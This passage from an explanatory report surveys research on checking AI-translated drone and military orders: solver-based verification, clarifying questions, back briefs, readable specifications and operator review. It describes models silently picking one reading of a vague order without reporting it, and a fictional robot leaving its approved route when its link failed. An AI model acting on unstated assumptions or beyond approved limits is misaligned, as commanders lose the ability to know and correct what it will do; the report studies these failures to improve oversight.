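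This method could also catch the fleet-wide battery rule from the river-villages example. The solver might produce a plan in which one drone lands with an empty battery and the others have enough charge left to meet the fleet total. A language model that interprets "every drone" correctly should reject that plan.

On four collections totalling 444 problems, the method raised average accuracy from 56.6 to 65.5 per cent with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and from 62.5 to 72.8 per cent with DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025. Passing every check is also a useful sign that a program's answer is right, which it was 91.5 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 78.5 per cent with R1. R1's figure is lower partly because of a small sample, since on one collection it seems that only three programs passed every check and two of them gave the right answer.

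However, the checks are so strict that only 34.2 per cent of GPT-4o's correct answers and 23.0 per cent of R1's passed all of them. A staff that trusted only fully verified programs would have to review most of the correct ones by hand.

Some wrong programs also passed, including one for a shift-scheduling problem in which the program and the model's answers relied on the same misunderstanding of "start time". Missing constraints are a more basic weakness, because the solver builds its questions from the constraints in the program. If the hospital rule were absent, no question would test it. The system would catch the omission only if a sample plan happened to cross the zone and the model flagged it.

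### A scorer trained on right and wrong programs

SemOPT assesses programs with a small model trained for the job instead of a general-purpose model. Zhou and colleagues started with problems with known optimal objective values and had a language model write many programs for each. They labelled a program right if it returned the known value and wrong if it ran but returned another. They created more wrong programs by damaging right ones.

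The scorer, based on Qwen3-4B, learns from pairs of programs for the same problem:

```
loss = -log( sigmoid( score of right program - score of wrong program ) )
```

The sigmoid function converts the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when the right program scores far above the wrong one, and it grows when the wrong one scores higher.

In use, the system accepts the first program if its score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it searches for a better one, starting with the overall approach, then the equations, then the code, so it can abandon a bad choice of variables instead of adjusting equations that depend on it. With GPT-4.1 Nano, a small 2025 model, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 64.3 per cent on IndustryOR and from 41.4 to 82.9 per cent on Mamo ComplexLP.

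The scorer is less reliable than those gains might suggest. Given a right and a wrong program, it scored the right one higher 74 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the collection. Without the training, the same small model did so 55 to 62 per cent of the time. The trained scorer is accurate enough to guide a search through many candidates, but it would be a weak basis for approving a single mission.

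The training labels are also imperfect. OptArgus found that a program can return the right value and still contain an error, and about 15 per cent of the edits Zhang and colleagues made to damage programs left the problem equivalent. Still, SemOPT also beat its strongest fine-tuned rival on 100 problems where the researchers compared the equations with reference versions and had people audit them, so the scorer seems to have learned more than how to match answers.

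Adapting the method to drones would require creating a large set of orders with known best values. Zhou and colleagues recommend that experts review any generated model before use.

### Comparing equations and code with a logic solver

ORSMT does its main check with a "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT) solver instead of relying on a language model's judgement. The solver either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic statements or proves that none exist. Such a proof covers every possible plan, whereas VeriSimpl's questions cover only a few.

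The system first converts the written equations and the problem built by the code into the same exact form. It then asks the SMT solver a series of questions:

- Does any plan satisfy the equations but not the code, or the code but not the equations?
- Do the two objectives rank any pair of plans differently?
- Is the reported plan feasible, does it have the reported value, and is any other plan better?
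- If someone has supplied formal requirements from the original text, can any plan satisfy the equations or the code but break a requirement?

The equations and the code state the same problem if they allow the same plans and rank them in the same way. Otherwise, the SMT solver returns a counterexample. In one IndustryOR problem, the equations required at least as many planes as boats, while the code required at least as many boats as planes. Both gave the correct answer of 623, so comparing the answers did not reveal the mismatch. The solver found that one plane and no boats satisfied the equations but not the code.

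ORSMT can repair this mismatch by rewriting the code to fit the equations or the equations to fit the code. Both repairs produce a perfect match and the same answer, so the only way to tell which inequality was right is to check the original text.

### Why agreement rose faster than correctness

The main experiment used 3,034 problems and six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024, giving 18,204 results:

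| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Equations and code agree | 7,867 (43.2%) | 16,053 (88.2%) |
| Correct answer | 4,931 (27.1%) | 7,309 (40.2%) |
| Both | 4,588 (25.2%) | 7,308 (40.2%) |

After the repairs, agreement between the equations and the code rose by 45 percentage points, but the share of results that were both correct and in agreement rose by only 15. Agreement also became a worse sign of correctness, as the share of matching results with the right answer fell from 58 per cent to 46 per cent.

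The way ORSMT produces agreement explains much of this. It generated new code from the equations when they were readable, and equations from the code when only the code was usable. This raised the number of matches from 7,867 to 15,724 without any further use of a language model. For the smallest model, agreement rose from 25.0 to 93.4 per cent, well above the largest model's 67.7 per cent before repair, but its final results were correct for only 684 problems, fewer than a quarter.

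Of the 7,857 new matches, 1,717 described problems that no plan could satisfy, although only two of the 3,034 original problems are infeasible. The rule for choosing the final results also kept any numerical answer the original program had returned and built matching equations and code around it, which preserved wrong answers as well as all 4,931 correct ones.

Even before repair, a match between equations and code is weak evidence that the model read the request correctly, because the same model wrote both in one response. After ORSMT has generated one from the other, their agreement provides no additional evidence about the original request. In a test with OptiMind, a stronger system trained for optimisation, ORSMT added 683 matches but only 19 correct answers.

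A problem about tour packages shows the difference. The text described the task as finding the cheapest combination of packages that stayed within two capacity limits and met two minimum quality levels. The equations contained one capacity limit and the code contained both, but neither included the quality requirements, so the best plan was to buy nothing, at a cost of zero. Adding the missing capacity limit to the equations made them match the code, but the best plan was still to buy nothing. Restoring the quality requirements from the text raised the cost to the correct 16,300.

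Proving that the equations and the code state the same problem still has a narrower use, because a person who has checked the equations then doesn't need to check the code. A mismatch also shows that at least one of the two is wrong, even when the answer looks right.

Checking a result against the original request requires formal requirements from another source. In a separate audit of 654 results, Zhang and colleagues took these mainly from published reference solutions. ORSMT proved that 293 results met all their requirements and left 232 undecided. The other 129 failed at least one requirement, though 75 of them broke only conventions about symmetry. Like the task lists in the twenty-robot simulation, such requirements wouldn't come with a new military order.

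A language model also reviewed 1,452 results against the text. When asked for one overall judgement, it flagged only 11 of the 576 wrong answers. When it had to check every constraint, variable and objective term, it flagged 410 of them, but also 373 of the 876 right ones. Reviewing line by line seems much better at finding errors, but it also raises many false alarms.

For drones, the SMT solver may be most useful for enforcing standing rules. Engineers could write the hospital zone and the battery reserve as formal requirements once, without a language model, and the solver could then prove that no plan allowed by a new specification breaks them. This would detect a missing hospital rule even on a day when the best route avoids the zone. But large missions could be a problem. ORSMT reached a decision within ten seconds for 94.6 per cent of the test problems, but for only four of the 14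 with at least 1,000 constraints.

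## Vague orders and the readings a model chooses for them

Suppose a commander has two drones and orders them to search the two river villages first. Each village takes 20 minutes to search, and the only other site, a farm, takes 30. Travel times are short enough to ignore. The planner has two sensible plans:

| | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Villages finished | Everything finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
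| Plan 1 | Village A, then the farm | Village B | Minute 20 | Minute 50 |
| Plan 2 | Village A, then village B | The farm | Minute 40 | Minute 40 |

If "first" is a rule that no drone may start on the farm until both village searches have ended, only plan 1 is acceptable. If "first" is a preference, the model might write this objective function:

```
cost = (finishing time of everything) + w * (finishing time of the later village)

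Plan 1:  50 + 20w
Plan 2:  40 + 40w
```

Plan 2 has the lower objective value whenever w is below 0.5. With w at 0.3, for example, the values are 56 and 52, so the solver will correctly report plan 2 as optimal, and one village will have to wait until minute 40. The commander receives a valid schedule with no error message and no sign that the model treated "first" as a preference or set w to 0.3. Neither reading of "first" is a mistake, unlike the mix-up between metres and kilometres.

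Always treating "first" as a rule wouldn't solve the problem. With a third drone, the planner could search all three sites at once, finishing the villages at minute 20 and the farm at minute 30. The rule would make the third drone wait until minute 20, so it would finish the farm at minute 50, and the villages would be finished no sooner. Most commanders would probably consider that a misreading.

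The system could turn the threshold of 0.5 into a good question by asking whether finishing the second village 20 minutes sooner, as Plan 1 does, is worth finishing the whole mission 10 minutes later.

### What an order can leave open

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, distinguish vagueness, where a requirement lacks a precise value or condition, from ambiguity, where it has at least two plausible meanings. Orders to robot teams can be unclear in at least five ways:

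| What is unclear | Example | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "Search the two river villages" | Which two, if three lie near the river |
| Scope | "Photograph the roads and bridges north of the river" | Whether "north of the river" applies to the roads too |
| Strength of a priority | "Search the villages first" | Whether this is a rule or a preference, and how strong a preference |
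| A missing number | "Stay out of the hospital's airspace" | How wide and how high the zone is |
| Timing | "Report back soon" | How long the drones may take |

The scope example resembles one in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025). Someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", and the right query depends on whether the budget applies to both genres.

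An unclear reference or scope usually has only a few possible readings, so software can list them. A missing number has too many possible values to list, so someone has to supply it. An unclear priority can involve both problems, since it could be read as a rule or a preference, and a preference also needs a number for its strength.

### "As soon as possible"

Vague timing caused a documented error in a study of aerospace requirements by Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*. When a control system receives a verified waypoint command, it should "as soon as possible" start adjusting its heading, and ultimately bring its deviation below 2 degrees. In simplified form, with the arrow meaning "if... then", the formulas were:

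```
Model:      G(command → (F adjusting ∧ F small_deviation))
Engineers:  G(command → (X adjusting ∧ F small_deviation))
```

The model used F ("eventually") for the start of the adjustment, but the engineers wanted X ("next"). A vehicle that began turning an hour later would therefore satisfy the model's formula. As with the loose formula for "visit A before B", a planner would accept this one without reporting an error.

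The engineers' version is also only one reading. It requires the adjustment to start at the next moment. A vehicle that had to finish another manoeuvre first would break the rule even if it started as soon as it could. A penalty for delay would be closer to the literal words.

Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. By itself, the model translated 49 correctly. They then had it break each requirement into a tree of conditions and time expressions, and used fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. This raised the number correct to 99. They attribute the remaining 13 errors to ambiguous wording or missing context. Engineers used a diagram of the tree to correct all 13 within 10 minutes.

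Newer models would probably avoid many of GPT-4o's errors without the tree. But even a better model can't determine from "as soon as possible" how much delay the writer would accept, so unclear wording is likely to cause a growing share of the remaining errors.

### What guessing costs

The best measurements of guessing come from programming and office work. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) took clear programming problems and removed the goal, removed constraints or replaced exact terms with vague ones. GPT-4o solved 8.94 per cent of the altered problems when it had to write code without asking questions, and 89.02 per cent once the researchers had supplied the missing information. It did worst on the problems with vague terms, solving 6.71 per cent.

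These figures probably overstate the harm from vagueness in a typical order, because some of the problems gave no way to infer the intended task. In one, "add up the even numbers in a list" became "process" the list. GPT-4o also could not ask for clarification, so the test measures how much guessing hurts results but not how often models guess when they could ask.

In the main test, eleven coding models and agents were told to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. Their first replies identified between 54 and 66 per cent of the missing technical details. Over a longer conversation with a simulated user, GPT5-Coder recovered 95 per cent and CodeLlama-70B 39 per cent. Li and colleagues say the most common failure in first replies was assuming a detail without asking, but they don't count the cases. For example, CodeLlama-70B took "organize" to mean "sort in ascending order" and wrote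 the code, while GPT5-Coder asked whether it meant sorting and, if so, in which direction.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did count how often models asked. They took long computer tasks and deleted one or two pieces of information from each, producing 285 unclear versions. Models could put questions to a simulated user who knew what was missing. These are the results for 100 tasks that required models to choose and use software tools:

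| Model | Runs in which it asked | Success with full instructions | Unclear, no questions allowed | Unclear, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |

Three models scored 100 per cent with full instructions because the researchers chose tasks that those models could complete. A task also counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked, whereas a drone mission usually allows only one attempt.

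In 100 unclear coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 81 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69 to 91 per cent, but Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79 per cent. In office tasks, the five models gained only four to seven percentage points from being able to ask. Models could work out some of the missing information themselves, so not asking isn't always a mistake. A model that asks good questions in one kind of work may not do so in another, so a drone team would have to test its model on its own orders.

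A model can do worse when a detail is vague than when it is missing. In the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6 per cent of the time when the researchers deleted a detail, but 19.2 per cent when they replaced it with something like "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording encourages confident assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice. If so, an order to search "the usual area" could be riskier than one that doesn't mention an area.

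### Finding the ambiguity by translating several times

A model can only ask about "first" if it notices that the word has more than one meaning. Fang and colleagues' system, which translates requirements into signal temporal logic, looks for disagreement between several translations of the same sentence:

1. A trained detector looks for missing times, values or conditions, and a language model asks the user for them.
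2. A second detector judges whether the completed requirement is ambiguous.
3. If it is, the model translates it several times, with a setting that encourages variety.
4. The model back-translates the formulas and looks for differences.
5. It asks the user about the part that differs.

For the river-villages order, one translation might treat "first" as a hard constraint and another as a weighted term in the objective, and that difference would prompt a question about the word. But if every translation used the same weighted term, there would be no difference to ask about. Requests for help based on conformal prediction have the same weakness.

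General-purpose models were poor at recognising ambiguity. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 51 to 55 per cent of requirements correctly, little better than guessing. Three computer science students with basic training got 72 per cent right, and the trained detector got 93 per cent. The researchers had used GPT-4o to rewrite clear requirements as ambiguous ones, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting.

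Telling five general-purpose models to ask questions raised their translation accuracy by about four to six percentage points on one collection of requirements, but lowered it by 0.8 to 3.2 points on another. The full system, which uses trained detectors, scored 67.1 and 70.7 per cent on the two collections, compared with 52.8 and 57.2 per cent for the best system that didn't ask questions.

Unusually, real people answered the questions in this study. All ten participants had experience with this kind of logic, but they hadn't written the requirements. When different participants answered questions about the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87.2 per cent of the time.

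The paper's own worked example shows that a good question isn't enough. The requirement is that if signal x1 exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x2 will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The user explains that x2 should decrease by 0.5 and that the 30 seconds begin when x1 first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

```
F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)
```

The brackets give time limits in seconds. Under the logic's standard rules, [0,30] counts from the start of the whole period, not from the moment x1 exceeds 0.2. And x2 < 0.5 requires a value below 0.5, not a fall of 0.5. The system asked about both problems and got clear answers, but the formula reflects neither answer.

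### Asking for missing numbers

Missing numbers are easier to find, because a program can't run without them. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) uses GPT-5.3-Codex to translate an incomplete description into an optimisation program. Software then looks for numbers in the program that don't appear in the description, treats them as guesses and asks the user about them. It puts each answer directly into the program and solves the problem again.

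The researchers tested this on 1,723 problems from seven collections, after replacing important numbers with phrases such as "some quantity". An answer counted as correct if its objective value matched the reference:

| Collection | Correct without questions | Correct with questions | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| NL4Opt | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
| IndustryOR | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
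| Mamo ComplexLP | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

These gains are large for so few questions, but the simulated user made the task easy by always giving the exact value, even when asked only whether it was above or below a threshold. A commander might say "about half a kilometre" or not know.

Asking questions also couldn't fix a badly structured program. Even when the text included every number, the system got only 46.0 per cent of Mamo ComplexLP right. On IndustryOR, accuracy with questions fell from 64.3 to 9.5 per cent when the much weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs.

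The solver estimated how much each missing number affected the result, so that the system could ask about the most important ones first. This ranking made almost no difference to average accuracy across the collections, which was 66.4 per cent with it and 66.1 per cent without it. The system could ask up to 30 questions and usually needed only one or two, so the order had little chance to matter. Ranking might be more useful for a commander who has time for only one question.

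With this method, the software would ask about w = 0.3 in the river-villages order if the model read "first" as a preference, because that number didn't come from the order. Reading "first" as a rule adds no such number, so the software wouldn't ask about that choice. Under either reading, it might ask about the battery reserve, because it matches digits but not number words such as "a fifth".

### When asking doesn't help

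The gains were much smaller in an October 2026 study by Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), *Eliciting Specifications*. They used 189 tasks in which a model must write a program's specification in Lean, a language for statements and proofs that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked up to three or ten questions about each task and wrote a clearer description. One of four models then turned the description into a specification:

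| Model writing the specification | Correct without questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

None of the changes was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. GPT-5.6 with up to three questions came closest (p = 0.065), solving 24 tasks it had previously failed and failing 12 it had previously solved. The simulated developer who answered the questions could see the correct specification and the tests, which made the conditions favourable.

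With up to ten questions, Sonnet 4.6 fixed 26 tasks but broke 34. The largest losses were in postconditions, the parts of a specification that state what must be true of the result. Allaham and colleagues think the model lost useful information from the answers when it wrote the Lean version, much as it did in the signal example.

Sadeghi and colleagues probably found much larger gains for two reasons. They deliberately hid important numbers, so there was more to recover, whereas the Lean tasks kept their original descriptions. They also inserted each answer into an existing program, while Allaham and colleagues had a model write the specification from a new description, which could introduce new mistakes. A drone system could use the safer method by changing only the constraint or weight that the question was about.

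### The cost of a question

Every question takes some of a commander's time and attention. Pu and colleagues tested whether a model would take this into account by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user, then counting its questions over 300 runs:

| What the model knew about the user | Questions | Share of task steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, interrupt only if essential | 124 | 56.0% |
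| No special instruction | 186 | 62.6% |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 64.9% |

Without any questions, the model completed 39.3 per cent of the steps. The first 124 questions coincided with a gain of almost 17 percentage points, while going from 186 to 266 questions added only 2.3 points. This suggests that a few well-chosen questions provide most of the benefit. The study didn't measure how much the interruptions would burden a real person.

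It isn't clear whether a system should ask its questions together or one at a time. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT5-Coder tended to combine them and needed 1.5 turns on average to recover a detail, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked piecemeal and needed 2.4. But when Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in questions, the fault it found most often was combining several questions into one. Both studies used simulated users, which never get tired or answer only half of a message.

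Timing probably matters more for drones. Before launch, a one-minute question about "first" is worth asking if it saves a village an extra 20-minute wait. After launch, the link may fail before anyone can answer, so the system needs a default reading and should tell the commander what it is while the link still works.

### Showing several readings at once

Saparina and Lapata propose giving the user several labelled answers instead of asking a clarifying question. They train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. The reward rises as the model covers more of the valid answers to an ambiguous request, and falls if it invents alternatives when the request is clear. They report that the model covers more valid answers than the methods they compared it with.

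For the two-drone mission, a planner could solve both readings and show the commander this:

```
"First" as a rule         Villages finished at minute 20, farm at minute 50
"First" as a preference   Farm finished at minute 30, villages at minute 40
```

This seems better than asking "Is 'first' a rule or a preference?", because the commander can see what each answer would do. It works best with only a few readings. If "first" has two readings, the battery reserve has two and "the river villages" could mean any of three pairs, there are already 12 combinations. Software could shorten the list by merging readings that lead to the same plan, but those readings might lead to different plans later if a drone failed and the planner had to start again.

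A list can also create false confidence. If the list omits the reading the commander had in mind, people who see two labelled options may be less likely to think of a third. A list is also little help when the order leaves out a number, such as the size of the hospital zone. Asking for the number directly is simpler.

### Tests with robot teams

At least six published studies of robot teams include vague or ambiguous orders, but none appears to count how often the software chose a reading without reporting it. In most of them, the robots must infer the missing details. Shi and colleagues' household test, for example, has 25 such commands, and LaMMA-P and Kawabe and Takano's system were tested on similar tasks. *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025) describes a method that uses common sense to complete household requests that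 don't mention every object. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) reports simulations and real-robot experiments in which a small onboard model interprets ambiguous instructions.

A benchmark that accepts only one final state for a vague command can reward guessing. A model that silently picks the expected reading succeeds, while one that responds with a clarifying question may get no credit.

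OATH, the delivery system from Li and colleagues, asks for clarification instead of guessing. Given "get that robot over there to handle it", it detects that the order doesn't specify which robot or where "there" is. It can't work this out because its language model doesn't receive the robots' current positions. A system with those positions and a record of where the operator was pointing might not need to ask, so the commander could focus on questions that only the commander can answer.

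To test directly whether software silently picks one reading of a vague order, researchers would use orders with two readings that lead to different plans. They would ask the people who wrote the orders which plan they wanted, then count how often the software asked for clarification, showed both plans or picked one. Aruta and colleagues' 31 ambiguous sentences, each of which needed two formulas, could partly guide such a test, but they aren't orders that anyone has to carry out.

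## Checking the translation with the person who gave the order

In armies, the person who receives an order already explains it back, which exposes unstated choices before anyone acts on them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a robot does this. A soldier is badly wounded in battle and enemy weapons rule out evacuation by air, so the commander sends the casualty to a field hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle.

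The robot offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, and the best hidden is so steep that it would use up the robot's energy. The third runs partly under trees, along a track that debris may block. The commander chooses the third and tells the robot to "prioritise concealment over speed". The robot must report immediately if its exposure rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. Before setting off, it confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints.

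### What a back brief should catch

Hepworth and colleagues call this message a back brief. The U.S. Army distinguishes back briefs from confirmation briefs. In a confirmation brief, given straight after an order, subordinates state how they understand the intent and their own tasks, which can reveal that they misunderstood the order. In a back brief, they explain how they plan to carry out the mission, which can reveal a plan that follows the order but wouldn't achieve what the commander wants. Sherman's letter to Grant served as both kinds of brief.

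A useful back brief includes something that wasn't in the order. Repeating "concealment over speed" only confirms that the robot received the words. A reply such as "I will slow down on dusty ground, even if the trip takes 3 per cent longer" would show the commander how the robot interpreted them.

Reading an order back can miss situations the order doesn't cover, as the rest of the story shows. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent to the travel time. The robot asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves once the message arrives, and Hepworth and colleagues treat the decision as the kind of initiative a human subordinate would show. But the order didn't say what to do if the link was lost. The robot would have exposed that gap by telling the commander, "If I can't reach you, I will take the detour,"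 but not by reading back the 5 per cent limit.

The limit is also ambiguous. The robot had already slowed down to raise less dust, and it counted the resulting 2 to 3 per cent delay against the limit, although the commander mentioned only delays from leaving the route. The commander also didn't specify whether delays add up, so a 3 per cent slowdown and a 4 per cent detour could each be acceptable while their total is not.

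### A specification the commander can read

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, from July 2025, defines a user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. Only the user knows what is in this set, so only the user can confirm that a specification matches it. The specification therefore has to be readable to the user.

The paper's system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for managing computers remotely. Its specifications use a formal language that resembles English:

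```
Request        Move the file at /scratch/file.txt
               to /home/user/data.txt

Specification  move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
               to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The added word "remote" matters because Ansible runs on one computer, the controller, and manages others. A request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within a managed computer, from the controller to that computer, or the reverse. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they tried output the second. Because the models agreed, comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake, but a user who read "from controller" could have objected.

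Readers also shouldn't need specialist knowledge. A specification can refer to software by its ordinary name, and a trusted database supplies the technical name for each operating system. Similarly, a drone specification could refer to "the hospital zone" and take the boundary from a reviewed map.

A specification leaves some details open, so the design includes an "assumptions check" that lists the choices a program made beyond the specification, such as installing extra software. For the casualty robot, the list might include what the robot will do if the link fails.

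On 21 programming tasks, Astrogator verified 83 per cent of the correct programs and identified 92 per cent of the incorrect ones. These results don't measure how well people understand the specifications. The researchers left the translation of requests into the specification language for future work. In the evaluation, they accepted any program that satisfied its specification, without asking a user about the program's assumptions.

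Language close to English can also mislead, because a familiar word may have a formal meaning that the reader doesn't know. The specification "visit A before B" looks right whether it stands for the strict formula or the loose one. "No robot may enter B until one has reached A" is clumsier but much harder to misread.

### Words, plans and differences

A commander could also check the resulting plan, or the differences between several candidate readings. For the river-villages order, each would expose different errors:

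| Error | Specification in words | Resulting plan | Differences between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery rule covers the fleet as a whole | Visible, if the commander notices "combined" | Visible only if a drone lands nearly empty in this plan | Visible only if another reading covers each drone |
| Hospital rule is missing | Visible only to someone who looks for it | Hidden if today's routes avoid the hospital | Hidden if every reading omits it |
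| Weight on "first" is too low | Visible as a number that is hard to judge | Visible as a late search, without the reason | Visible if a higher weight gives a different schedule |
| Wrong village | Hidden if the text says only "the river villages" | Visible on a map | Visible only if another reading picks a different village |

The plan is probably the quickest to check and the best for catching grounding errors. But it shows little about rules that don't affect today's routes, and it doesn't show why the drones will act as they do, which the Pentagon wants operators to understand. The differences between candidates take the least reading, but they help only if at least one candidate is right.

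A commander who has only a minute might do best to look at the map and at any differences that change the plan, while a staff officer reads the whole specification. A fixed form would make omissions easier to spot, since "No-fly zones: none" stands out more than a missing sentence.

### When the summary repeats the mistake

A readable summary can mislead the commander if it describes the order instead of the formal specification. For example, a model that writes the fleet-wide battery rule and then summarises it with the order still in its context may write "every drone will land with a fifth of its battery", which matches the order but not the equations. The commander would then approve a specification that nobody had described. *claimcheck* reduces this risk by hiding the original requirement from the model that writes the description, and ClarifySTL back-translates several formulas to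 look for differences, but both still rely on a language model to describe the formal text.

Fixed templates remove the model from this step. Ordinary software recognises the form of a constraint and puts its values into a sentence that engineers wrote in advance:

```
b[i] - used[i] >= 0.2 * C[i]   for every drone i
"Each drone must land with at least 20% of its battery capacity."

sum of (b[i] - used[i]) >= 0.2 * (sum of C[i])
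"The drones together must land with at least 20% of their
 combined battery capacity."
```

The software never receives the order, so the template can't repeat it. If the model wrote the second constraint, the commander will read the second sentence.

This works only for constraints that engineers anticipated, so it suits typed plans and fixed menus of tasks. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, proposes such a menu. If an operator says "send two drones to patrol the perimeter", the system converts the command into one of its predefined task types, with places, times and any stated limits. It can show the operator this interpretation and a summary of the planned actions before the drones move. The paper describes a concept and reports no test with operators. De Cubber and Doroftei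 acknowledge that allowing more expressive commands could make the system less predictable.

A model that writes its own equations could produce a constraint that fits no template. The software should flag that constraint, because a read-back that left it out would still look complete. Templates also don't reveal bad grounding. If the model attached the name "Village A" to the wrong coordinates, the name would still appear correctly in the read-back, and only a map would show the mistake.

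### A test with ten drone operators

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, tested operator review in simulation. Three expert, four intermediate and three novice drone operators each used four methods in ten disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. One drone mapped obstacles, another searched for survivors by their body heat and a third relayed communications. A collision, a lost link or entry into a dangerous wind zone counted as failure.

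In the full system, the operator saw a short summary of the plan and could inspect the model's reasoning and code. The drones moved only after the operator confirmed the plan.

| Method | Successful missions | Average time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes Python code | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Language model without added knowledge or examples | 11% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Full system without operator review | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
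| Full system with operator review | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 100. The full system lowered the score by 42.9 points compared with writing Python by hand. That is a drop of about 60 per cent, although the paper reports it as 42.9 per cent. Writing Python by hand is slow, so a map-based interface would have been a fairer comparison. The language model, Qwen-14B-Chat, is small and old, and a current one might need less correction.

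Review added 76 seconds on average and raised the success rate by 32 percentage points. Operators reported a lower workload with review than without it, but the paper's text reverses these two scores and describes review as a small extra burden. The study is therefore weak evidence about how review affects workload.

Without review, 19 per cent of missions failed because of wind zones, 12 per cent because of a badly placed relay and 7 per cent because of path-finding errors. The wind zones appeared at least a minute into the mission, so a summary written before launch could not have included them. Even if review had prevented every relay and path-finding failure, that would account for only 19 points of the 32-point improvement. The rest must have come from avoiding wind zones, probably because operators passed on new information such as weather alerts.

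Ji and colleagues' results support keeping a person involved during the mission, but they don't show whether people under time pressure notice when the model summarizes an order incorrectly. The mission's objectives were the same every time, so the model had little opportunity to misread an order, and the researchers did not deliberately insert any false summaries.

People may not reliably notice mistakes in the translation. Pilots repeat air traffic controllers' instructions so that the controllers can catch mistakes, but controllers sometimes miss one, which is called a "hearback error". *Towards Formal Verification* cites a study in which users initially accepted 66 per cent of an AI tool's Ansible suggestions, but kept only 60 per cent of those unchanged. Some users may have planned to edit the code from the start, but their first approval was often not their final judgement. A commander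 may have no chance to reconsider after launch.

A direct test would show operators a mix of correct and subtly wrong read-backs under a time limit, then count missed errors and false alarms. It should include long runs of correct read-backs, because people may stop reading carefully when the system is nearly always right.

### Rules of engagement reviewed in advance

Commanders would have less to check in a hurry if someone had already reviewed the standing limits. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose keeping rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan as legal documents with executable parts. A planner writes the order in its usual format and pairs its paragraphs with fixed rules. Each rule states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer reviews the documents before the mission.

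Software then tests each action against the rules and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. In a fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone carries some of the rules on a chip, so it can refuse a forbidden manoeuvre in mountains where it has no link. While the drone is out of contact, its authority expires at limits set in the plan. A similar rule could have set how far the casualty robot was allowed to go without a reply.

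The proposal assumes that a drafter can turn a written limit into a definite rule without changing its meaning. This works for "stay at least 500 metres from the hospital" but not for "use no more force than necessary", which requires judgement. Blycha and colleagues accept that only prescriptive rules are easy to code. Other provisions would go to a person or to software that interprets the text, and using software brings back the risk of a misreading. The commander and legal officer still decide whether an attack is proportionate.

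They also warn that badly drafted documents can do more harm than good. The system would record who approved a rule, but it wouldn't stop someone from approving it without thinking.

### Testing a plan against a stated limit

Bagci and colleagues start with limits that are already numerical, for a system that plans air strikes in a commercial wargame simulator. At least 90 per cent of crewed aircraft must survive, and the survivors must return with at least 15 per cent of their fuel. The study's only rule of engagement bars crewed aircraft from closed airspace. The plans may break these limits in no more than 5 per cent of missions.

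Even "no more than 5 per cent" has two readings. In the paper's introductory example, situations A and B are equally likely, and the planner has three options:

| Option | Expected score | Breaks a limit in A | Breaks a limit in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Stand down | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

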